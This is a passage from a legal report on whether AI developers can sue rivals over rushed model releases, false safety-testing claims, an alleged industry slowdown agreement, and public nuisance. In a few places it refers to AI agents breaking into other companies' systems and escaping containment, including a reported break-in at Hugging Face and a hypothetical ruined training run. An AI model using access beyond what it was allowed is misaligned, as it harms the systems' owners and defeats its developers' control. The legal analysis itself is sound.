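The equivalent in AI might be a rich company that gives a model away to bankrupt a startup and plans to withdraw the model afterwards. Developers in a release race want the customers for themselves, so *Tuttle* would not have helped Google even if Altman timed the launch of GPT-4o to beat the company.

### California's wrongful-act requirement

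B's most obvious claim for its lost customers is interference with prospective economic relations, a tort that protects business a company expects to get but has no contract for. The leading case in California is the state supreme court's *Della Penna v. Toyota Motor Sales* (1995). John Della Penna bought new Lexus cars from American dealers and resold them in Japan. Toyota's American distributor had forbidden its dealers to sell cars for export and sent them a list of "offenders". Della Penna's suppliers stopped selling to him.

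Under the older rule, the plaintiff needed to prove only that Toyota had knowingly disrupted his business, and Toyota then had to justify its conduct. One law professor had complained that foreign lawyers reading this rule might think all of American industry was presumptively illegal. The court changed the rule to require plaintiffs to prove that the defendant's conduct was "wrongful by some legal measure other than the fact of interference itself". The jury had found for Toyota under a similar instruction, and the court let the verdict stand.

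The standard jury instruction, *CACI No. 2202. Intentional Interference With Prospective Economic Relations* (Justia, 2003), also requires that the defendant knew of the business relationship and either meant to disrupt it or knew that disruption was substantially certain. A surely knew that some of B's subscribers would switch, but people who had never dealt with B had no relationship for A to disrupt. In *Westside Center Associates v. Safeway* (1996), a California appeals court rejected a claim for interference with a whole market of unidentified buyers.

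### Whether carelessness toward the public is wrongful enough

B can point to A's failure to test the model properly as a wrong separate from taking customers. In *Korea Supply v. Lockheed Martin* (2003), the California Supreme Court held that conduct is wrongful in the required sense if it violates a statute, a common-law rule or another definite legal standard. A company had allegedly won a South Korean military contract with bribes and sexual favors, and the court let the losing bidder's representative sue. Laws against bribery mainly protect the public, so B could argue that the rule against carelessness should count too, even though it mainly protects users and bystanders.

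Cornell offers some philosophical support for this. He argues that false advertising and monopolistic practices break rules that protect everyone, but that a competitor who loses business as a result has a personal grievance, not just a citizen's disapproval. If he is right, B could have a complaint against A without having a right to the customers.

But a bribe is unlawful as soon as someone pays it, whereas negligence is not a tort until it injures someone. B loses its customers in May, but nobody is hurt until July, and the hospital's claim then does not make A's earlier sales a wrong to B. Cornell also argues against an established view. He quotes Judge Benjamin Cardozo, who wrote in 1928 that a claimant must show a wrong to herself, not merely to someone else. Testing for only a week is careless because the model may injure people, and B's loss of subscribers is not that kind of harm.

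Other authorities also count against B. A 2018 draft of the newer *Restatement*, published by the ALI Adviser, covers interference with existing contracts and treats a separate legal wrong as sufficient only if it is intentional. Courts are unlikely to require less when the claimant has no contract. California courts do not accept every legal wrong either. Mondaq's *Breaching a Contract May Be Wrong but It Isn't Independently Wrongful* (2021) reports that an appeals court held that breaking a nondisclosure agreement was not enough by itself.

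B would have a better argument if A had broken a statute by releasing the model. If A's published safety framework promised four weeks of testing for catastrophic risks, A violated SB 53 by releasing after only one. A would reply that only the attorney general can enforce SB 53. That may not defeat B's claim, because courts do not let competitors sue under the federal law against foreign bribery either, and the claim in *Korea Supply* still went ahead. No court appears to have decided whether a violation of SB 53 would support such a claim.

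Even then, B would have to prove that it would otherwise have won the customers. If A had also tested for four weeks, both models would have come out on 22 May, and B might have won about half of the 200,000. That gives B no better than an even chance of winning any particular customer. In *Youst v. Longo* (1987), the California Supreme Court refused to award lost prize money to the owner of a horse that a rival driver had allegedly whipped during a harness race, partly because the result of a race is too uncertain. Sales are easier to predict than horse races, but a new model has no sales record on which to base a prediction.

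The same court was similarly cautious in *Roy Allan Slurry Seal v. American Asphalt South* (2017). Two paving companies alleged that a competitor underbid them for 23 public contracts by paying its workers less than the law required. This resembles a release race, since the competitor allegedly gained an advantage by skimping on something the law requires for other people's benefit. The paving companies lost because a bidder for a public contract has only a hope of getting it. The court therefore did not need to decide whether underpaying workers was a wrong competitors could complain about.

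Pressure to cut tests gives B no additional claim against A. If B keeps testing for four weeks, it loses customers, and the privilege to compete protects A from liability for that loss. If B cuts its tests, that is its own decision, and the people its model injures can sue it. B would be unlikely to recover those damages from A, because competing for customers is not the kind of encouragement that makes one company liable for another's carelessness. B would also have to prove that it knowingly tested too little, and the people it injured could use that evidence against it.

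### When one accident hurts the whole industry

After the hospital accident in July, B could sue A for negligence over the business it lost. The claim would be difficult because this is pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not follow from injury to the claimant's own person or property.

The California Supreme Court's *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019) explains why courts seldom compensate such losses. In October 2015, a gas storage facility near Los Angeles began leaking, and the gas company took four months to stop it. About 15,000 people temporarily left the area, and local businesses, including a taekwondo school, a day care center and a restaurant, lost many of their customers. None of the plaintiffs claimed injury or property damage, and the court unanimously rejected their negligence claims.

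Justice Cuéllar could see no sensible way to limit liability. The businesses wanted compensation for everyone operating within five miles of the leak, but a shop 5.1 miles away might have lost as much as one 4.9 miles away. Suppliers and laid-off employees would seek compensation next. Liability also had no obvious end date, because the businesses said trade would never fully recover while the facility remained in use.

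California makes an exception when the defendant was carrying out a transaction meant to benefit the claimant. In one case, a contractor who finished renovating a restaurant late had to compensate its operator, although the building's owner had hired him. A did not test its model for B's benefit, so the exception does not apply.

B's best reply is that there are only a few frontier developers and A could name them all. In 1985, New Jersey's highest court let an airline sue a railroad over a fire that had closed its terminal for 12 hours, because the airline belonged to a small and particularly foreseeable group. But the California Supreme Court declined to follow that decision, and almost every other court has avoided it. Lost trust in AI would also hurt chip makers, cloud companies, startups that build on other companies' models, and all of their employees. A court would have trouble explaining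 why it compensated B but not them. Cuéllar left open whether the same problems arise in cyberspace, citing a Pennsylvania case about a data breach. But a data breach produces a list of the people affected, while a general loss of trust does not.

He also reasoned that a company that had to compensate every business inside an evacuation zone would have a reason to keep the zone small, perhaps by withholding information from officials. This argument applies even better to AI than to gas. If A had to pay for the industry's lost sales, its bill would grow as more people learned what had happened at the hospital, so A would have a strong reason to keep quiet about an accident that SB 53 may require it to report.

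Losses from new regulation are even harder to recover. The legislature chose to pass the rule, perhaps because of risks that B's model also poses. B's overall loss is also uncertain, because some hospitals may switch from A to B after the accident, and a rule requiring four weeks of testing would burden A more than B, which already tests that long.

The businesses near the gas leak objected that companies will be careless if they don't pay for all the harm they cause. The court answered that the gas company was already paying a great deal. It had spent about $450 million on remedial measures and agreed to a $120 million settlement, and some 50,000 people had sued it for property damage. This answer is weaker for an AI accident that does little physical damage but frightens customers away for a year. A legislature could allow claims for such losses, as California's did for oil spills. Its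 statute lets people who earn at least 25 percent of their income from activities that use natural resources recover lost profits, without proving fault, when a spill damages those resources.

### False claims about safety testing

B has a stronger case if A lied. Suppose A's sales pages say that its model "completed four weeks of independent safety testing", when it had one week of internal tests. The Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, also allows suits over false statements of fact in commercial advertising. The privilege to compete does not protect A here because lying to customers is a wrongful means of winning them.

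In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014), the US Supreme Court explained who can sue for false advertising under the Lanham Act. Static Control made chips that let other companies refurbish Lexmark's printer cartridges, and Lexmark had allegedly told those companies that using the chips was illegal. The Court allowed Static Control to sue, although the two companies were not direct competitors. A claimant must have lost sales or reputation as a direct result of the false advertising, usually because deceived customers took their business elsewhere. Customers who merely bought a disappointing product cannot sue under the act.

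B is a direct competitor and plainly qualifies, but it can recover only for customers who chose A because of the false claim. Suppose a survey suggests that 4% of the 200,000 would have waited for B's model if they had known the truth. B has then lost 8,000 customers, and at $100 of profit each, its damages are $800,000. The other 192,000 wanted the newer model or didn't care how long A had tested it. The share who would have waited might be much higher among hospitals and banks, which have more reason to ask about testing before they buy.

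The statement must also be specific, because courts do not treat vague boasts such as "We take safety seriously" as statements of fact. A claim that tests prove something is easier to attack, because many courts let the claimant win by showing that the tests do not support it. The technical report that a developer publishes with a new model may not count as advertising, but it would come closer if A's sales staff quoted it to customers.

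False advertising law does little for B's other injuries. Hospitals that stop buying AI after the accident are reacting to the accident, not to A's advertisement. But if A later falsely tells customers that every developer's model has the same fault, B can sue over the business it loses as a result. If B cut its own tests because it believed A's claims about fast testing, it would have no Lanham Act claim over that decision, since the act protects a company's sales and reputation.

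### Damage to a rival's own systems

When A's agents ruin B's training run, it hardly matters that the two companies compete. B can bring the same claims as any other company whose systems AI agents break into, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. It can sue for trespass to chattels if someone at A aimed the agents at B's network, and for negligence if the agents escaped because A had contained them badly. A ruined training run is probably enough harm for a trespass claim, unlike a few copied files.

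Suppose repeating the run costs B $20 million and delays its next model by three weeks. A may argue that B's servers still work and that the lost data is not physical property. Courts have disagreed in other disputes about whether data counts as physical property. If B wins that argument, it can claim the profit it lost during the delay as well as the cost of repeating the run, because the lost profit follows from damage to its own property. B could therefore recover for customers it lost through the delay A's agents caused, but not for those it lost because A released its own model three weeks early.

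### Whether rivals should police each other's testing

Competitors would in some ways be excellent enforcers of safety. B's engineers know how long proper tests take and can examine A's model as soon as it comes out. B can also pay for a lawsuit and has its own experts, whereas Ramakrishnan fears that injured people will have trouble finding them. Above all, B suffers its loss at launch, so it could sue before anyone gets hurt.

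The US Supreme Court gave a similar reason for allowing competitors' suits in *POM Wonderful v. Coca-Cola* (2014), a dispute over a juice label. The Court observed that competitors often notice misleading marketing sooner than regulators do. POM later lost its case before a jury, so a well-informed competitor is not always right.

A claim for lost customers might also be large enough to deter haste. In the example at the start of this report, a developer that cut its tests gained 20 overall, while its careful rival lost 30. If the rival could sue for that 30 and had a better than two-in-three chance of winning, the developer would expect to owe more in damages than it gained by cutting tests, even if no injured user or bystander sued.

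But B's loss is a poor measure of the danger because it depends on how many customers A won. A would owe more for a popular and fairly safe model than for an unpopular and dangerous one. If A also compensated everyone it injured, it would pay 80 for 50 of harm to outsiders. B would want to sue over any early launch, whether or not A had tested properly, because even a weak suit could delay a competitor and expose its internal documents. The California Supreme Court had this kind of problem in mind when it required proof of a wrongful act, quoting an earlier court's fear that companies would have to justify their ordinary business "at the whim of a rival".

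Competitors would also be least reliable as plaintiffs when both had cut their tests, which is when the public would most need a lawsuit. A and B could each use the other's internal messages in a countersuit, so probably neither would sue. If one did, they might settle by agreeing on when to release future models, which could harm customers without making anyone safer.

It therefore seems right to deny B a claim for customers it loses to a faster competitor, even a careless one. Suits over false safety claims carry less risk of suppressing competition, because A can avoid them by telling the truth, however early it releases. They also make it riskier to pretend to have tested. But they do nothing about a developer that tests for only a week and either says so or says nothing. Disclosure laws such as SB 53 help a little by making developers publish statements that competitors can check, although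 B could sue over such a statement only if A also used it in advertising.

| B's injury | Best claim | Main obstacle | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers lost to A's earlier release | interference with prospective economic relations | the privilege to compete, since carelessness toward the public is probably not a wrongful means | B loses, unless a court accepts a violation of SB 53 as the wrongful act |
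| Customers lost to A's false safety claims | false advertising under the Lanham Act | proof that the claim, not the earlier date, won the customers | B can recover for those customers |
| Pressure to cut its own tests | none that fits | cutting was B's own decision | B loses and may have to compensate its own victims |
| Lost trust or new regulation | negligence | the loss is purely economic | B loses |
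| Damaged systems | trespass to chattels or negligence | intent for trespass, property damage for negligence | B probably wins if the damage is more than copied files |

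## Why tests of fair competition fit release races poorly

A developer that loses customers to a rival's hasty release is unlikely to succeed under the interference torts, so it might turn to statutes on unfair competition, most obviously California's UCL and federal antitrust law. Under both, courts judge a company's conduct by its effect on competition. A rushed release usually passes such a test, but an agreement among developers to slow down may fail it. Since September 2026, four companies have been defending a lawsuit that accuses them of making such an agreement.

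### The three branches of the UCL

In *Cel-Tech Communications, Inc. v. Los Angeles Cellular Telephone Company* (1999), the California Supreme Court explained that the UCL's three grounds (unlawful, unfair and fraudulent practices) are separate, so a practice can be unfair even if no other law forbids it.

Under the "unlawful" branch, a claimant can borrow a violation of another law, even one that gives private parties no right to sue. In 1998 the same court allowed a private UCL suit accusing a supermarket chain of selling cigarettes to minors, which a criminal statute prohibited. A developer could similarly argue that a rival broke SB 53 by ignoring its own published safety framework. Only the attorney general can collect penalties under SB 53, but under *Cel-Tech*, another statute blocks a UCL claim only if it actually bars the claim or clearly permits the conduct. No court appears to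 have decided whether SB 53 does either.

The "fraudulent" branch covers practices likely to deceive the public. Like false advertising law, it would apply to a developer that lied about its tests.

If the developer had broken no statute and told no lies, a rival would have to sue under the "unfair" branch. The unfair competition statute does not define "unfair". Before 1999, some California courts had called a practice unfair if it was unscrupulous or substantially injurious to consumers, and skipping safety tests might well have qualified. *Cel-Tech* rejected that definition for suits by competitors.

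### What *Cel-Tech* requires

Los Angeles Cellular was one of two companies that the federal government had licensed to provide mobile phone service in the city. It sold phones below cost to attract subscribers, each of whom it valued at $1,500. Companies that sold phones but were not allowed to sell service could not match its prices, because they had no subscription profits to cover the losses.

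The California Supreme Court thought that the older definitions of unfairness gave businesses too little guidance and could lead judges to ban healthy competition. It decided that when a company sues a direct competitor, "unfair" means conduct that does one of the following:

- threatens an early-stage violation of an antitrust law
- violates the policy or spirit of such a law, because its effects are comparable to a violation
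- otherwise significantly threatens or harms competition.

The court sent the case back to the trial court without deciding whether Los Angeles Cellular had been unfair. It emphasized that the company's privileged position might allow a strategy its competitors could not copy. It also warned judges not to interfere with tactics that all companies are "free to meet or counter with their own strategies".

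Competitors have found the test hard to meet. In *People's Choice Wireless, Inc. v. Verizon Wireless* (2005), independent dealers complained that Verizon made them wait for certain phones. A California appeals court rejected the claim because the dealers had not shown harm to competition. If Verizon's head start over the dealers was not enough, a developer's head start over a rival is unlikely to be enough either.

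### Why a hasty release usually passes

Releasing a model early gives customers another choice sooner. It may also lower prices, both because the developer has spent less on testing and because its rivals have to respond. Judges applying *Cel-Tech* would normally regard these effects as signs that competition is working.

The test of fair competition leaves out whether a release was careless. In the earlier example of a four-week delay, releasing immediately was careless under the Hand formula if courts ignored profit that only moved between competitors.

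| Effect of releasing four weeks early | Amount | In the Hand formula | In a test of harm to competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users get the model sooner | $15 million | favors release | favors release |
| The developer saves the cost of testing | $5 million | favors release | favors release if prices fall |
| Profit moves from the rival | $60 million | ignored, on the better view | ignored |
| Other people face more expected harm | $40 million | counts against release | ignored |

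Both tests can exclude the $60 million of business stealing, but they differ over the $40 million. A test that also excludes the $40 million counts only the benefits of the early release.

The court's remark in *Cel-Tech* about strategies that everyone can copy makes the mismatch worse. The phone sellers in that case could not obtain a cellular license, whereas any developer can shorten its tests. A judge would therefore see haste as a fair tactic that rivals are free to match, even though the expected harm to other people doubles when they do.

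An early release could still fail a test of fair competition in unusual circumstances. A dominant developer might give its model away at a loss until its competitors collapsed, or sign contracts that stopped cloud companies from hosting anyone else's model. Its competitors could then complain about the pricing or the contracts, but their complaint would not depend on how long the developer had tested the model before release.

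The court limited its definition to suits between competitors. Other California courts have used several tests when consumers sue. Some weigh the usefulness of the conduct against the gravity of the harm. Others consider whether the injury to consumers was substantial, whether benefits to consumers or competition outweighed it, and whether consumers could reasonably have avoided it. These tests are much closer to the Hand formula, so a court is more likely to consider the developer's testing in the Raine family's UCL claim than it would be in a claim by Google.

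### Court orders and refunds, but no damages

A private claimant who won under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) would not receive much money. Under the UCL, courts can order a company to stop a practice and return what it took, but they cannot award damages. Since 2004, private claimants have also needed to have lost money or property in order to sue. A family that paid $20 a month for ChatGPT might get those payments back, but it could not be compensated for a death.

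A rival would probably recover nothing. In *Korea Supply*, the suit over the South Korean military contract, the California Supreme Court held that the UCL did not entitle the claimant to the commission it had expected to earn, because the claimant had never owned that money. A claim for the profit from 200,000 lost subscribers would fail for the same reason.

Under the UCL, public officials can collect civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, which go to the government. For private claimants, the law is mainly a way to obtain a court order, and the nonprofits suing over the Hugging Face break-in are using it for that purpose.

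### Why antitrust law leaves bystanders out

The Sherman Act of 1890, the main federal antitrust statute, prohibits monopolization and agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A developer that rushes a release on its own has made no such agreement, and being first to market does not make it a monopolist.

Congress wrote the act to keep markets competitive, on the theory that competition gives customers better products at lower prices. Other laws deal with pollution, fraud and injuries. Keeping these aims separate also limits what judges have to decide. If harm to bystanders counted in an antitrust case, so would benefits to them, and every cartel could argue that its high prices were good for the public. A judge would then have to decide how much competition each industry should have.

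The U.S. Supreme Court case *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) concerned an ethics code that prohibited the society's members from submitting competitive bids, so a client had to choose an engineer before discussing the price. When the government sued, the society argued that price competition would lead engineers to do inferior work and endanger the public.

The engineers' argument is close to the argument about release races. Each engineer would have to cut corners to win the job, so they all agreed not to compete in the way that caused the corner-cutting. A bridge collapse could also kill people who had never hired an engineer.

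Justice John Paul Stevens accepted that competition might lead some suppliers to sell defective products. He still refused to consider whether competition was good or bad for engineering, because Congress had already decided that question for the whole economy. An industry that wanted an exception had to ask Congress. He added that customers who can choose between offers get better safety and quality as well as better prices.

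That last point is persuasive when applied to a client who can compare two engineers' records, weaker for a driver who crosses the finished bridge, and weaker still for someone whose hospital is attacked with a model she has never used. But Stevens's ruling does not depend on the point being true in every industry, because he thought the law prevented courts from making exceptions even where competition did harm.

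The ruling does not prohibit every agreement that improves safety. Companies can still argue that an agreement makes a market work better, for example by giving customers reliable information, but not that customers would be worse off with more competition. An agreement to publish test results in a common format is therefore much easier to defend than an agreement to release models less often.

### The suit over slowing down

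On 18 September 2026, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in federal court in Northern California. They allege that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow the development of AI, and they want to represent other paying subscribers nationwide (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

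The complaint relies on a statement from July and an exchange on 12 September. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026), senior staff at several major AI companies signed the July statement. The signatories said competitive pressure was too strong for any company to slow down alone, and asked governments to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* describes the companies themselves as the signatories. The difference matters because an employee who signs an open letter does not necessarily commit her employer to anything.

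On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together and put more effort into safety. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, publicly agreed with him that day. Altman wrote that "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have.

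Amodei had anticipated the legal problem, and in his essay he asked the government to mediate such discussions, or at least to issue a "narrow waiver" for some conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety rules but did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to start work.

The subscribers say that an agreement to develop AI more slowly than companies would under competition makes their subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a company slowing down for its own reasons. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also accept companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warns that AI could kill everyone if profit-seeking companies control its safety through private deals.

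Suppose a slowdown delays an improvement by two months, and each subscriber would have valued the improvement at $5 a month. Ten million subscribers would lose $100 million, and because antitrust law triples damages, the companies would owe $300 million. If the delay also averted $400 million of harm to people who do not subscribe, the companies apparently could not use that as a defense under *Professional Engineers*.

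The subscribers would find it much harder to prove a real loss. They sued six days after the essay, when a slowdown could hardly have affected any product. They would have to show which improvements were late, and that the agreement caused the delay rather than technical trouble or a safety incident at one company. They could ask a court to block a future slowdown without proving past damage, but they would still have to prove the agreement.

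The only public ruling so far is procedural. Koenig (2026), in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*, reported on 27 October that the subscribers were opposing SpaceXAI's attempts to separate itself from the case and to invoke arbitration. Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, reported on 16 November that a judge had refused to let it separate. No court appears to have decided whether the four companies agreed to anything.

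### Whether public endorsements amount to an agreement

Companies can form an antitrust conspiracy without a signed contract or a secret meeting. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the alleged restraint as a public agreement. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight and demanded restrictions on how other cinemas showed their films. The distributors largely complied. The Supreme Court held that joining the plan, knowing that it depended on the others taking part, was enough for a conspiracy.

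Amodei's essay somewhat resembles that letter because both proposed a joint plan that would work only if competitors took part. But the cinema manager had set minimum ticket prices, so anyone could check whether the distributors had complied. "Pacing the frontier" does not specify which model a company should delay, or for how long. Someone can agree that the industry ought to slow down without promising to slow down.

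Altman's promise about evaluators is more definite. He made it in reply to a competitor, and promising to match a rival looks more like an agreement than expressing general approval does. But what he promised is less harmful to customers, because a company can let outsiders inspect its work without delaying any release. For the same reason, the promise alone would not show that the companies had agreed to slow down.

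The subscribers therefore need evidence of what happened afterward. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that companies that merely behave alike have not necessarily conspired, and that a complaint must allege facts suggesting an agreement. Public statements can help meet that requirement. In 2016 a federal judge in Washington let passengers proceed with a suit against four airlines that had allegedly coordinated limits on the seats they offered, partly by telling investors about their "capacity discipline". But the passengers could point to years of such statements and to actual limits on seats.

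OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is not a clear equivalent, because the company had its own safety reason and had already paused training in August, before Amodei's essay. If each company can point to a separate safety problem, a jury may reasonably conclude that they slowed down independently.

The July statement makes that explanation slightly harder to defend. Courts look for conduct that would have been against a company's interest unless its competitors did the same. By signing a statement that no company could slow down alone, the signatories helped the subscribers argue that a later slowdown must have been joint. The statement could also help an injured person in a negligence suit, as evidence that developers knew competition was reducing the time for safety work.

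The statement is probably lawful as an attempt to influence governments. Since a 1961 case about railroads that campaigned against truckers, the Supreme Court has generally allowed competitors to lobby together, even for laws that would reduce competition. The essay and the replies are also speech, but this would not protect an agreement made through them. *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an entry in MTSU's encyclopedia of First Amendment law, notes that the engineers' free speech and association objections failed.

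The claim looks weak on the evidence made public so far. The endorsements show that four executives wanted the same thing, and perhaps that each hoped the others would act. Messages about which models to hold back, or a schedule that all four companies followed, would make the claim much stronger.

### Safety as something companies compete over

One reply to the complaint that competition law ignores safety is that customers care about safety, so companies compete to provide it, and a law that protects competition protects safety too. If developers secretly agreed to test for no more than a week, they would deprive customers of a safer product, and antitrust law would prohibit the agreement just as it prohibits price fixing.

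The best American example is the government's 1969 case against General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. Time magazine reported at the time that the government had encouraged the carmakers to develop pollution controls together, then accused them of using the cooperation to hold the controls back. In *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970), the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California summarized the charge as a conspiracy to eliminate competition in researching, making and installing the equipment, and in buying patents on it.

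The carmakers had signed an agreement in 1955 to share patents and technical data. It also barred each of them from announcing a new device without the others' consent. A grand jury investigated for 18 months but did not indict anyone. In October 1969 the companies settled the government's civil suit without admitting fault.

*United States v. Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of the United States*, a summary in the Environmental Law Reporter, explains that the settlement barred automakers from sharing confidential information on emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators. A later version of the settlement, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), also barred agreements to delay installing the devices, but allowed joint research that was otherwise lawful.

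In a similar case in 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, although the technology to do so was available. Daimler was not fined because it had reported the agreement.

These cases support the reply only by showing that governments can use competition law against companies that agree to provide less safety. The alleged AI agreement was to provide more safety and slower progress, so the subscribers have to argue that competition would have made developers safer anyway. That is what they mean when they complain, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, that the plan "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability".

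The carmakers' case also doesn't apply to a developer that cuts its tests without consulting anyone. In the table of payoffs at the start of this report, both developers cut their tests even though they had no agreement.

### People who buy nothing

Customers pay for safety that protects them. Suppose a $20 pollution device on a car prevents $100 of harm spread over a city of ten million people. The buyer's share of the benefit is a thousandth of a cent. Hardly anyone would choose a car because it had the device, so a carmaker that installed it voluntarily would mostly lose money.

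The same applies to much of the harm that safety tests guard against. Customers will pay for a model that gives accurate medical answers or keeps their files private, but they have little selfish reason to pay for one that refuses to help strangers attack a hospital. Some may prefer a model that refuses less.

In the four-week example, suppose that users bear $10 million of the $40 million in expected harm and bystanders bear the other $30 million. Even if users knew and cared about their share, they would still want the model released immediately, because having it sooner is worth $15 million to them. Treating safety as quality therefore counts the users' $10 million but not the bystanders' $30 million.

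Competition can protect bystanders indirectly. A 1960 California law let the state require exhaust controls on new cars once it had approved two devices. A carmaker that proved a device worked could thus help force all its competitors to install one, which helps explain why the industry might have wanted to keep such results secret. A new AI safeguard could have a similar effect through negligence law, since a jury is more likely to expect a precaution that another developer already uses. An agreement to keep safeguards secret would therefore hurt bystanders, even if no customer would have paid for the safeguards.

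But people who breathed the polluted air could not get a remedy under the antitrust laws. After the settlement, states, cities and others sued the carmakers. In 1973 a federal appeals court rejected claims for damages, including those of farmers who blamed smog for ruining their crops. The claimants then asked for an order requiring the carmakers to install pollution controls, at their own expense, on cars they had already sold.

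Judge Manuel Real of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California dismissed 34 suits against carmakers in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973). He assumed that the carmakers had agreed to delay available pollution-control devices, and he accepted that smog had caused widespread discomfort and some illness. But he found that courts had only used antitrust orders to protect or restore competition, and that the claimants were trying to "squeeze a nuisance body into an antitrust form".

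The claimants had weakened their case by conceding that they would not prove any specific delay, or any plot against other makers of pollution-control devices. Better evidence might have persuaded Judge Real that competition had suffered, but he would still have considered antitrust law the wrong remedy for dirty air. Someone injured by a model she never used would face the same objection, even if she could prove that every developer had secretly agreed to skip the test that would have protected her.

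### Waivers, standards, statutes and acting alone

Amodei's narrow waiver would let developers discuss safety without fear of an antitrust suit. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it does not intend to challenge a plan, but subscribers could still sue. Binding protection generally has to come from Congress. The Defense Production Act already gives companies a defense to antitrust claims if they follow a voluntary agreement that the government has approved, and officials used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. Stretching it to cover the pace of AI development would require a willing president, and Fortune reports that Donald Trump has rejected the calls for regulation.

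The carmakers' history suggests keeping any waiver narrow. Officials encouraged the carmakers to cooperate for the sake of public health, then spent years investigating whether the companies had used that cooperation to do less. A waiver for sharing test results and reports of dangerous behavior would carry little risk of this. If it also covered release dates, developers could use it to protect their profits, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether a delay was for safety. One model is the 1982 judgment, which let the carmakers enter agreements that the government had approved in writing.

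Developers could instead help an independent body write testing standards. Courts usually tolerate safety standards if the process is fair. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that makers of steel electrical conduit could be liable for recruiting 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic conduit. A standard that three large developers wrote to suit themselves, and that a startup could not afford to meet, would raise the same suspicion.

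A standard that describes which dangers to test for carries less antitrust risk than one that requires everyone to wait four weeks, because companies could still compete to finish good tests sooner. But a standard doesn't restrain a developer that ignores it, and the others would risk a new antitrust suit if they agreed to boycott that developer.

Legislation avoids both problems. A statute that required particular tests before release would bind every developer, and a company could obey it without its competitors' consent. Legislators can also consider the harm to bystanders that antitrust judges leave out, and Stevens thought legislators should decide when an industry needed less competition. SB 53 largely lets each developer choose its own tests. Tests written into a statute may be out of date within a year, and a state law could not bind a developer that released its models only abroad.

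A developer can also slow down on its own, without a waiver or statute. *The United States Supreme Court Decision* (1980), published in an engineers' journal, explained that the 1978 ruling did not require anyone to submit competitive bids, but only stopped the society from prohibiting them. Similarly, antitrust law does not require Anthropic to release a model it considers dangerous, and the subscribers say they would not object if it waited.

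Developers have a commercial reason not to slow down, because a careful developer loses customers to a hasty one. The signatories of the July statement evidently believed they were in this position. Tort liability that outweighed the gain from cutting tests would remove that reason without any agreement between developers. If two developers slowed down because of liability, each would be acting alone, so subscribers would have no agreement to challenge.

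## Public nuisance and suits to stop development before further harm

A plaintiff cannot win a negligence suit until a model has hurt someone, and by then the developer has already released it or lost control of it. Public nuisance, an older tort, lets a judge order people to stop endangering a whole community. Four nonprofits and nine state governments are now asking judges to apply it to frontier developers and to limit what those developers may build next.

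### What makes a nuisance public

The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* defines a public nuisance as an unreasonable interference with a right common to the general public, such as the right to use a highway. California's Civil Code also requires the nuisance to affect a whole community or a considerable number of people at the same time. Florida's complaint against OpenAI relies on a looser definition: "any annoyance to the community or harm to public health".

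In a negligence case, the jury considers how careful the defendant was toward the injured person, while in a nuisance case the court considers whether it is reasonable for the community to put up with the harm. A factory owner who knows his smoke is choking a town can be liable even if he runs the factory as carefully as anyone could. The usual remedy is abatement, a court order for the defendant to end the nuisance or pay to clean it up.

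Public officials bring most public nuisance suits because a private person can sue only over a special injury, one that differs in kind from what everyone else suffers. This limit keeps courts from hearing the same complaint thousands of times. If a builder leaves rubble across a road, a cyclist who hits it and breaks her arm has a special injury, but commuters who lose ten minutes do not. Losing sleep over AI would not qualify either, but Hugging Face could probably show a special injury from the July break-in by OpenAI's agents.

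Courts disagree about whether companies can create a public nuisance by selling a product. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was poisonous. Oklahoma's highest court refused in 2021 to extend public nuisance to a company that made and marketed opioids. Rhode Island's highest court reasoned in 2008 that many private injuries do not amount to the violation of a public right.

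The Rhode Island reasoning would be a problem for a state that relies on a series of suicides among ChatGPT users. It is less of a problem for the nonprofits, because a disease designed with an AI model's help would threaten everyone at once.

### The nonprofits' suit

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in a state court in San Francisco. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that they want an immediate order banning the defendants from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best current model. Public Citizen's co-president, Robert Weissman, accused the companies' executives of "rushing to develop and deploy ever-more advanced AI systems". CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers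 can't control their own tech* (2026) quotes the plaintiffs' side as complaining that the labs "keep racing".

To win, the nonprofits need to establish five things:

1. The companies are building systems they cannot control, which endangers the public.
2. This is a public nuisance, which California law forbids.
3. The UCL lets private claimants sue over it.
4. The nonprofits have lost money or property because of it.
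5. The danger will continue unless a judge stops development.

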